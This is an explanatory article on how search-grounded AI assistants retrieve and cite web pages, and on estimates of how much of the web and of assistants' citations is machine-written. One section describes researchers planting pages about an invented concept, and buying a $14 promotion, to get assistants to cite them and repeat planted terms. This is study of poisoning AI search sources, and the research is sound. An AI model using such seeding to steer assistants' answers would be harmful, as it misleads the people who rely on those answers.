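# Search-grounded AI assistants and machine-written web pages

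## How search-grounded assistants find and cite pages

A search-grounded assistant is an AI assistant that retrieves web pages for a question and bases its answer on them, usually with links to its sources. ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents that match the question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. This lets an assistant answer questions about events after its training, and lets readers check the answer against its sources. It also makes the answer depend on what is on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, so some of what assistants retrieve and cite was written or edited by AI.

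A web page can be machine-written, inaccurate, or published to influence assistants, and any one of these can be true without the others. Discussions of machine-written pages often conflate them. A language model can write an accurate article, and people wrote false and promotional ones long before language models existed.

Suppose someone asks a search-grounded assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the web holds three pages on the question: guidance from a national food agency, a post on a recipe blog, and an article that a language model wrote in a few seconds for a kitchenware shop's site. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. The system rewrites the question into search queries, a search backend retrieves candidate pages, a reranker reorders them, and a language model writes a cited answer from the passages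 that remain.

### From the question to the search queries

Assistants sometimes answer without searching. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their programming interfaces (APIs). OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini ran a search for 50.3% of them, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data for 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar, which has no option to skip the search, retrieved pages every time. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, it still gave a substantive answer from training alone. An assistant that answers this way retrieves none of the three rice pages, whoever wrote them.

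When the assistant does search, it rarely uses the question as typed. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected answers to 651 questions about US home internet for 90 days, then replayed the questions through the APIs to record the searches. Their results are for small models (GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT) and commercial questions, but few other studies examine this step so closely. ChatGPT split a question into about four keyword-style queries, kept 43% of its words, and added the current year to 23% of the queries. The rice question might become "cooked rice fridge storage days" and "leftover rice food safety 2026". Adding a year favors pages that mention that year, and recent pages are more likely than old ones to be machine-written. The queries also vary between runs. Two runs on the same day shared 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages, so the shop's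 article could appear in one answer and not the next.

### Retrieval by words and by meaning

A retriever scores documents against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. The standard method for matching words is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the score of a document *d* for a query *q* as

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

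The sum runs over the query words that occur in the document. The logarithm gives rare words more weight, where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and df(*t*) is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word found in 10,000 of them (such as "rice") gets a weight of about 4.6, and a word found in 300,000 (such as "days") gets 0.85. The other fraction grows with the number of occurrences, tf, but by less each time, and adjusts for the document's length *l* relative to the average *L*. With the adjustable constants *k*₁ and *b* at the fairly common settings of 0.9 and 0.4, one occurrence of "rice" in a page of average length counts as 1, ten occurrences count as 1.74, and the value always stays below 1.9.

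BM25 can't match different words for the same thing. If the recipe blog uses "leftover pilaf" and "refrigerator", it gets no credit for "rice" or "fridge". The survey's example is a reader looking for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers". The formula also doesn't account for who wrote the page. The shop's article gets into the results if it contains the likely query words, which is easy to arrange when a model writes the text to order.

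Dense retrievers match questions to passages by meaning. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which one neural network turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers and another does the same for each passage. The system scores each passage by taking the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can then match a passage about "the villain Sauron". Because the passage vectors do not depend on the question, the system computes them in advance and encodes only the question when it arrives.

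The networks learn where to place texts by contrastive training. Each training example holds a question, one relevant passage and several non-relevant ones, and the training minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}}$$

where *s*⁺ is the score of the relevant passage and the *s*⁻ are the scores of the others. If the relevant passage scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss 0.41. Raise the relevant score to 4 and the loss drops to 0.07. Over many examples, training pulls questions toward the passages that answer them and away from the rest. For non-relevant passages, Karpukhin's team mostly reused the answers to other questions in the same batch of 128, plus one passage per question that BM25 ranked high although it lacked the answer.

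On questions from real Google searches, the dense retriever returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, whose question writers had the passage in front of them and so reused its words. The dense retriever's training rewards any feature that separates the marked passages from the others. Style could be such a feature, which could lead to source bias, a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text of the same meaning.

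Much of this training and testing relies on one collection, *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). It contains about a million questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine and 8.8 million passages from pages that Bing retrieved for them. For each question, human editors saw about ten passages, wrote an answer where they could, and marked the passages they had used. They did not have to mark every good passage, and *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) notes that the dataset has only a single relevant item per question. Developers often draw their non-relevant examples from unmarked BM25 results, so some passages that answer the question are treated as non-relevant. Microsoft released the data between 2016 and 2018, before ChatGPT, so people wrote nearly all of the passages, and experimenters who want machine-written text in the collection have to add it.

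The companies do not publish how their retrieval works. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT's ranking correlated more strongly with similarity of meaning (0.20) than with BM25 (0.08), though neither explains much of the order. Google's top 50 results for the same queries did not include 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, so the shop's article could do badly on Google and still reach the assistant.

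### Reranking, and how to score a ranking

A reranker is a slower, more accurate model that processes the query and a document together, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other. This means it can't compute anything before the query arrives. Running it on millions of pages for every question would take far too long, so systems apply it only to the retriever's first results. The MS MARCO reranking task, for instance, starts from 1,000 passages that BM25 has found. Here the shop's article could drop out because it mentions rice and fridges without giving a storage time, or it could move up if it answers the question more directly than the agency's page does.

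Researchers usually score rankings with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Human assessors give each document a relevance grade. A document with grade *r* at position *i* contributes (2^*r* − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1), so a relevant document adds less to the score the lower it ranks. The sum of these contributions is the DCG, and dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

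Say the assessors gave the agency's page a 2 and the blog post a 1, and the shop's article appeared later, so nobody graded it. Standard practice counts an ungraded document as not relevant. A retriever now returns the shop first, the agency second and the blog third:

| Position | Page | Grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop article | none, counted as 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Food agency | 2 | 3 / 1.585 = 1.89 |
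| 3 | Recipe blog | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

The total is 2.39. The ideal order, with the agency first and the blog second, gives 3.63, so NDCG is 0.66. If an assessor reads the shop's article and finds it as good as the agency's page, the article also gets a 2, the same ranking becomes ideal, and NDCG rises to 1. Researchers who mix new machine-written pages into an old collection for an experiment have to decide how to grade them, because the grades can change the result.

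### Retrieved, cited and used

After reranking, the system puts the top results into the model's input, often as passages instead of whole pages. Karpukhin's team split Wikipedia into 100-word blocks. In such a system, one good paragraph from the shop's article can reach the model without the rest of the article.

The assistant cites a small share of the pages it retrieves. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20, and all 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own searches. Part of the advantage of a high rank comes from position alone. When Chen and Koudas showed the models the same eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. The order made almost no difference for Gemini's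 model. Websites that ChatGPT's model would recommend without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other websites at the same rank, which puts a little-known kitchenware shop at a disadvantage regardless of who writes its articles.

Outsiders seldom see which pages an assistant retrieved but did not cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that Perplexity visited about a dozen relevant websites per question but cited only a few. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) compared the sources cited in ChatGPT's consumer interface with the search results that the interface exposes. Only 5 of the 604 cited addresses appeared in those results, so the citations cannot have been drawn from that list. API logs give a fuller record, but an API behaves somewhat differently from the consumer product. In *Sources of Truth*, 19.8% of API responses had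 no citations, compared with 7.3% of responses from the consumer products.

An assistant may also cite a page that had little influence on its answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures whether a page is chosen as a source separately from its influence on the text, since a link can appear next to a sentence that the page does not support. Liu and colleagues tested this by publishing pages about a made-up concept and planting invented phrases and figures in them as markers. From the time an assistant first cited these pages, 62.9% of answers cited them, but only 32.2% contained a marker. On Perplexity, 37.1% of answers cited the pages and none contained a marker.

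An answer can also include information that none of its cited pages contain. For 46% of the brands that ChatGPT named unprompted in the home-internet answers, no cited page mentioned the brand, and Chen and Koudas attribute much of this to the model's memory. So an answer about rice could link to the food agency but take its number of days from somewhere else. The measured share of machine-written pages therefore depends on where one counts. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) report separate shares for the whole pool of documents, the top ten results, and the citations.

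### What counts as machine-written, and how detectors decide

Machine-written text, or synthetic text, is text that a language model mostly produced, regardless of who published it. The shop's article is fully machine-written. If the food agency's staff wrote their guidance and had a model polish it, the page is AI-edited. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) classify text separately by who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, which gives four combinations.

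Two studies can classify the same page differently just because they use different cutoffs for AI-edited text. The benchmarks Desai's team used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies that label only above a certain amount of editing. EditLens, another detector, scores text on a scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts EditLens scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and everything between as AI-edited.

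An AI-text detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Supervised detectors learn from labeled examples of human and machine text. Others rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model; machine-written text usually has low perplexity. Both kinds make errors, which are measured by the false positive rate (the share of human texts flagged) and the false negative rate (the share of AI texts missed). A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

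A detector's false positive and false negative rates can be far apart. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram 3.3.2 on scientific abstracts. The detector wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of AI rewrites, depending on which model rewrote them. Fully AI-generated text is easier to detect. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the later Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of it and flagged none of 9,687 human texts. The choice of detector matters even more. On one set of human-written academic texts, *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% across detectors.

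AI-text detectors can wrongly flag human writing more often on web pages than on benchmark texts. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of the Pangram detector to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts, then ran it on English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. It flagged 4.5% of them, apparently in part because of site templates. If 100 of 1,000 pages were machine-written and the detector missed 28% of those, as it did on one benchmark, it would flag 72 machine-written pages and, at the 4.5% rate, about 40 human ones. More than a third of its flags would then be wrong.

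### Why this is not model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models degrade when developers train each new generation on text that earlier models produced. This effect, called model collapse, often comes up in discussions of AI text on the web. The damage occurs in the model's weights during training and builds up over successive models. Yu and colleagues use a separate term, retrieval collapse, for the effect machine-written pages can have on search results and the answers based on them.

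Search-grounded assistants can cite new pages quickly, without being retrained. Liu and colleagues drafted pages about a made-up concept with ChatGPT, edited them by hand and posted them on public platforms. Eight of ten assistants cited them within seven days. In another test, the team paid a marketing vendor $14 to publicize an invented research topic. The vendor's posts were online by 18:44, and by 19:44 Doubao, a Chinese assistant, had cited one and repeated its planted terms. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't give a success rate. The team deleted its pages about the made-up concept after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing them when the measurements ended on day 15.

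## How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from about 10% to about 50%, mostly because researchers sampled different sets of pages. Some sampled from an entire archive, including pages from long before ChatGPT, while others sampled only new websites or new articles. Detector errors can also shift an estimate by several percentage points.

### Pew's sample of English pages

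Most of these studies draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in total. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a free detector related to the commercial Pangram, on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher as showing signs of AI, so the count includes human text with substantial AI editing.

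In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI. With 10,000 pages, random sampling error is only about half a percentage point either way. The larger uncertainties are the detector's mistakes and the archive's coverage, which is thin for sites with logins or paywalls. Pew checked the free detector against the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed 96% of the time. Even two unrelated detectors would agree on most pages, because nearly all pages are human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 out of a possible 1.

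A snapshot also includes many pages that are too old to have been written with a chatbot. When the team kept only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the share rose to 35%. This second figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random subset. Blog posts and news stories, for example, probably have dates more often than business contact pages.

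The share also varies by type of address:

| Share of pages with signs of AI | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 1.09% | 0.83% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.35% | 4.59% | 1.03% | 0.76% |

The 2021 row consists almost entirely of false positives. The .gov figures are too small to show a trend, because the 2026 sample had 669 .gov pages and 0.76% of that is about five pages.

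### New websites and new articles

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured only new material. The researchers, from Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, used the Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 newly archived addresses, with no more than one per site. They kept the longest paragraph of each page's main text and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. Pangram v3 then classified the paragraph as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human. The combined share of AI-generated and AI-assisted text rose from near zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

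The team describes this as 35% of newly published websites, but each "website" in the sample is one paragraph from one page. Under the sampling rules, only the page has to be new to the Archive, not the site, so a new post on a ten-year-old site could qualify.

The highest of the three estimates comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by Graphite, a marketing agency that sells search-optimization services. Graphite picked 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and code marking them as articles. It kept only pages that its own classifier labeled as articles or listicles. It then ran three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and averaged their results. It classed an article as primarily AI if more than half of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted,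 or, for GPTZero, if its verdict was "AI" or "Mixed".

By this measure, AI wrote 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. The share then stayed level, at 50.9% in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The sample has roughly 3,000 articles per quarter since the launch, so sampling error alone could produce differences of one or two percentage points. Graphite released its classifications without the page addresses, so outsiders can't check individual articles.

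### Why 10%, 35% and 50% are compatible

| Study | Pages sampled | Age of pages | Counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of every kind | Any age | Signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, dated pages | English pages with a publication date | Since ChatGPT's release | Signs of AI writing or editing | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | One English page per site | New in mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
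| Graphite | English articles and listicles | New in early 2026 | Primarily AI | 50% |

The age of the pages explains most of the gap between 10% and 35%. Suppose the detector flags 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release and, by mistake, 1% of older pages. The overall share would then be about 10% if 26% of the pages in the snapshot were new (0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1%). The true proportion of new pages may be higher, because undated pages probably contain less AI text than dated ones.

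Graphite's figure of 50% is higher than Pew's 35% mainly because Graphite sampled only articles, which cost the least to produce with language models. Its sample leaves out product listings, forum threads and contact pages. Graphite's "primarily AI" rule is stricter than Pew's "signs of AI", which should lower its figure, but the effect is small because Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of the articles.

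Counting sites also gives different results from counting pages. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) found 18 websites that collect advertising revenue through the same account and together hold more than 290,000 machine-written posts. Each site covers one narrow topic, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. With a limit of one page per site, these sites would contribute at most 18 pages to the Internet Archive sample. In a random sample of pages, their share would depend on how many of their posts the archive had captured.

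The two 35% figures match partly by chance. Pew's covers everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026, while the Internet Archive figure covers new pages in mid-2025. Both rely on detectors from Pangram, so they could share the same errors. He and Govindan used a different detector, Binoculars, which relies on perplexity. They tested 15 pages from each of 117,069 sites and counted a site only if its informational text was mostly machine-written. Of the sites first archived in the first half of 2025, 25.0% met that standard, up from 2.0% in the second half of 2022. Their stricter definition should give a lower number, so 25.0% is broadly consistent with 35%.

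### Correcting for detector errors

If a detector's error rates are known, a short formula can correct the share it reports. The pages it flags are the machine-written pages it catches plus the human pages it flags by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-\text{true})\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Solving for the true share gives

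$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed}-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. For Pew's 10%, the false positive rate is fairly easy to estimate, because Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT. The false negative rate is harder, since nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be machine-written. The 28% miss rate on one benchmark is a reasonable starting point, though it comes from a different score threshold than Pew's. With those two values, the true share is

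$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{1-0.01-0.28}=\frac{0.09}{0.71}\approx 12.7\%$$

If the detector missed only 5% of machine-written pages, the estimate would be 9.6%, and if it missed half of them, 18.4%. Raising the false positive rate to 3%, with 28% of machine-written pages missed, lowers the estimate back to about 10%. Under the original assumptions, Pew's 35% for dated pages becomes 48%, close to Graphite's figure for articles.

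Correcting for detector errors barely changes Graphite's own estimate of the AI-written share, from 49.9% to 49.6%. Its three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and missed an average of 1.1% of articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had then edited. If the detectors missed 20% of the AI articles actually online, the corrected share would be 62%.

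The simple formula also assumes that error rates are the same for every page. Visokay and colleagues let them vary with language, text length, type of address and how well linked a site is, and so reached their estimate of about 24% for the whole crawlable web. For English-only pages they estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure from the same archive and the same detector family. The estimates differ partly because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes about 42% of all captures. They calculate that without this filter, and without separating the main text from the rest of the page, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, still above Pew's 10%. The two teams' different score thresholds may explain some of the remaining gap.

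Their result also depends on how much the detector's accuracy has drifted since 2022. Most versions of their model put the August 2026 share between 22% and 24%. A version with no drift gave 27.7%, but it fit the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false positive rate change continuously, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22% because new mistakes accounted for part of the recent rise in flags in this version. They couldn't tell from the data whether this version or the one they chose was more accurate.

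The differences between groups of pages are more stable than the total. In every version that allowed for both drift and change over time, .com had the highest share and .edu and .gov the lowest. The share rose steadily from the best-linked sites (11.6% in the main version) to the least-linked (27.5%), a group that includes small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. An assistant whose search backend favors well-linked sites would therefore probably retrieve less machine-written text. The estimate for pages with no English, 17.0%, is much rougher because the detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark.

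### Has the growth stopped?

The machine-written share that Graphite found has been flat since early 2025 is the share of new articles. The share of all web pages can keep rising as new pages replace old ones. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, half of them are machine-written, and the overall share starts at 10%. The overall share rises by 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8 points in the first year, to 18%, and by 0.2 × (50 − 18) = 6.4 points in the second. So if the plateau applied to all new pages, the overall share would grow more slowly every year.

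Recent data show the machine-written share of the web growing faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the total share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In Pew's data, the share on .com pages rose by 1.7 points between early 2024 and early 2025 and by 3.9 points over the following year. Both teams used versions of the same detector, so a change in its false positive rate could distort both results. If the acceleration is real, other kinds of pages may be catching up with articles, or sites may be replacing their pages faster.

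Pew also counted some features of AI writing without using a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026, with nearly all of the increase after 2024. The frequency of words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled by early 2024 but has barely changed since. These trends could reflect changes in the models as much as in the amount of AI text, and people may also have picked up some of these habits.

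Graphite hypothesizes that the plateau occurred because publishers learned that AI articles do poorly in search. It cites another of its own studies, in which such articles mostly didn't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Graphite sells help with search rankings, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It did not measure how much traffic the articles get, or whether publishers cut back because of poor results.

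Bing data from He and Govindan give the hypothesis little support. Between February and August 2025, they searched for 10,000 how-to questions, using titles from wikiHow, and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. These sites had a median rank of 12.0, compared with 11.0 for the others. At least one mostly machine-written site was in the top ten for 43.8% of the questions.

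This test compares only sites that made the top 20, so it wouldn't show whether Bing kept many machine-written sites out of its results altogether. Google may also treat these sites differently. But their business model suggests that many of them do get visitors. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or selling a service, on 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The machine-written sites were less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters and seemed to earn money from one-time visits. Such sites need a steady supply of new visitors, and search is an obvious source.

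Another possible explanation is that detectors are missing text from newer models. He and Govindan's series falls from 25.0% for sites first archived in early 2025 to 20.9% for January to July 2026, and they suspect this is why. Their method detected nearly all of the 45 test sites they made with Wix's AI website builder in April 2025. After Wix overhauled the builder, they made 67 more in September 2026, and the method detected none of them. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67. This is a weaker explanation for Graphite's plateau, because Graphite uses commercial detectors. However, publishers editing their AI drafts more heavily than before could also produce a plateau.

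In 2022, the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote in *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes, that experts expected as much as 90% of online content to be synthetic by 2026. The figure spread widely as a prediction about the web, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) still listed the report as a reference in September 2026. The text studies show that the forecast was far too high for text, but they can't test it fully because it also covered images and video. *Dream machine* (2026) repeats a later version, in which AI generates or assists with 90% to 99% of online content by 2030.

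### The quality of machine-written pages

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web changed in other ways as the AI share grew. They measured the AI share and six other qualities in each month's sample, then checked whether each quality rose and fell with the AI share. They found a clear relationship for two of the six.

The first was similarity of meaning, which the team measured by turning each page into a vector, much as a dense retriever does, and calculating how close pairs of pages were. Months with more AI text had more similar pages (a correlation of 0.47). The average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages. The AI figure is 33% higher, but both are close to zero, as one would expect from randomly chosen pages on unrelated topics.

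The difference in tone was larger. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest, and months with more AI text had more positive pages (a correlation of 0.56). The sentiment score is a rough measure because the classifier was trained on tweets and processed only the first 500 characters of each page. The type of page could explain part of both results. Marketing pages are cheerful and similar to one another whoever writes them, and businesses with something to sell use AI text heavily. The team did not compare AI and human pages of the same type.

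The study found no significant relationship between the AI share and the number of outbound links, repetitive wording, or uniformity of style. It also found no increase in verifiable falsehoods, although most of the US adults surveyed believed that AI was making false information more common. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and paid annotators searched for evidence on each claim. The share of claims that the evidence contradicted did not rise with the AI share. The correlation was −0.19, which is small enough to be chance (p = 0.27).

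This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as human ones. Fifty annotators checked five pages each, with some overlap, so the sample was fewer than eight pages per month. Only contradicted claims counted as errors, so invented details that nobody could confirm or refute were not counted. The study also correlates monthly averages and does not report separate error rates for AI and human pages. It could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy in either direction.

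## How often assistants cite machine-written pages

About one in ten English web pages shows signs of AI writing, judging by the July 2026 sample that Bestvater and colleagues collected, so assistants that chose pages at random would cite such pages about 10% of the time. Measured rates for real citations vary widely, from 7% to 43% for ChatGPT alone, and much of the difference comes from the kinds of questions researchers asked.

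### An audit of four assistants

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and tested the cited pages for AI text. They took 257 health questions, such as "can i use zofran and bisacodyl together", and 175 political ones from Search Arena, a collection of questions people asked search-grounded assistants in spring 2025. Search Arena's only environmental questions were about the weather, so the 280 environmental questions in the study came from the 2023 logs of a climate chatbot with mostly French users. The researchers dropped questions specific to countries other than the US.

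A script typed each question into the assistant's website, with web search switched on for ChatGPT, and copied the list of cited sources. The team avoided APIs because their answers can differ from what users see. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's API matched the sites ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages.

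Of the 2,848 answers, 91.2% had citations. These citations led to 26,266 different pages, and the team could extract text from 19,154 of them (72.9%). The rest included PDFs, images, videos and pages that were inaccessible or gone.

The commercial detector Pangram rated 2,916 of the readable pages "Highly Likely AI" and another 140 "Likely AI". Together these 3,056 pages make up 16.0% of the readable pages. The researchers left out 283 pages rated "Possibly AI", since that label could mean either that a person and a model wrote the page together or that the detector's result was uncertain. Including them would raise the share to 17.4%. If none of the unreadable pages were machine-written, the machine-written share of everything the assistants cited would be 11.6%. The researchers did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

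### How many machine-written pages the detector missed

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero before choosing between them. Both correctly classified all 200 human texts from before 2022 and all 200 texts that the team generated with recent models. They did worse on 105 recent articles that the team collected from seven sites that journalists had reported to be AI-generated. Pangram classified 33 of these articles (31.4%) as human, and GPTZero classified 32 as human.

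If Pangram misses 31.4% of machine-written pages and never flags a human one, the true share among the readable pages is 16.0% / (1 − 0.314), or about 23%. A small false positive rate would lower this estimate only slightly. Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts, but its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, in which case the correction formula from the previous section gives 21.5%.

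The miss rate is uncertain because nobody confirmed that AI wrote all 105 articles. The two detectors disagreed on 19 of them, and a calculation from the published counts shows that both classified the same 23 as human. If people wrote those 23, Pangram missed only 10 of 82 machine-written articles, or 12%, and the corrected share is about 18%.

The miss rate could also be too low, because the team counted most articles rated "Mixed" as AI in this test but excluded "Possibly AI" pages in the audit. Under the audit's stricter rule, Pangram might have missed as many as 47 of the 105 articles, which would put the true share at 29%. So 23% is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of roughly 18% to 29%. These figures all assume that the cited pages resemble articles from seven news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites, but many of the cited pages are quite different.

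People who follow the links would rarely learn that a page was machine-written. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages by hand for a statement that AI had been used and found none.

### Differences between assistants and topics

Copilot cited machine-written pages far more often than the other assistants. The first two columns of figures below come directly from the audit. The shares by topic are percentages of all the pages each assistant cited on that topic, calculated from the audit's counts.

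| Assistant | Flagged pages | Reported share | Environment | Health | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 27.8% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 782 | 14.7% | 13.4% | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 9.4% | 8.6% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages are not comparable with the overall 16.0%, which is a share of readable pages. ChatGPT's 7.3% is a share of all 10,453 pages it cited, including those the team couldn't read. The other three assistants' figures also seem to be shares of nearly all the pages they cited. If 73% of each assistant's pages were readable, the shares of readable pages would be about 37% for Copilot, 19% for Gemini, 13% for Perplexity and 10% for ChatGPT. The order stays the same, but each share is higher than the audit reports.

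Two of the paper's tables also contradict each other. One gives Gemini 5,168 cited pages and Perplexity 5,636, and the other swaps these totals. Gemini's total is probably the higher one, because 782 flagged pages can be 14.7% of it only if it is about 5,300 or more.

The flagged pages for the four assistants also add up to 3,633, which is 577 more than the overall count of 3,056. A page that two assistants cited counts twice in the larger number. The assistants' totals for all cited pages add up to only about 1,000 more than the number of different pages, so double counting would explain the difference only if flagged pages made up 58% of that overlap. They make up only 12% of all cited pages. The paper does not explain the difference, so the shares by assistant are less certain than the overall figure.

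Allaham and Diakopoulos write that environmental questions had the highest proportion of machine-written sources, but in their own figures health had the highest, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for the environment and about 11% for politics. Environmental questions had the most flagged pages only because they drew the most citations. Health had the highest share for every assistant except ChatGPT.

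An assistant with a low share of machine-written citations can still show users as many machine-written pages as one with a higher share, if it cites more pages overall. ChatGPT cited almost 15 different pages per question, about twice as many as Gemini or Perplexity, and roughly one of them was flagged as machine-written, about the same number as for Gemini. Copilot averaged 2.3 flagged pages per question and Perplexity 0.7.

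These averages overstate what ChatGPT users usually see, because the audit switched search on for every question. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* quotes an estimate from Similarweb, a web analytics company, that only 7% of ChatGPT responses in the US include citations. Forcing a search also changes the answers. For questions that never trigger a search on their own, Graphite found that forcing one changed the share of answers mentioning a particular name by 20 percentage points on average.

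### Which sites the flagged pages come from

Nearly all the flagged pages were on sites that the assistants seldom cited. According to the audit, the 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but had only 2.9% of the flagged pages. (The audit's list of individual domains suggests at least 4.3%, which is still very low.) Most of the cited domains (59%) appeared only once. Of the 6,258 domains with readable pages, 1,754 had at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of those had exactly one.

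The problem is hard to solve by blocking the worst sites. The 35 domains with the most pages flagged as machine-written had 24.7% of the total, so blocking them all would leave about three-quarters of the flagged pages. It would also block Reddit, Wikipedia and the US government's main archive of medical papers, which are on the list because assistants cite so many of their pages.

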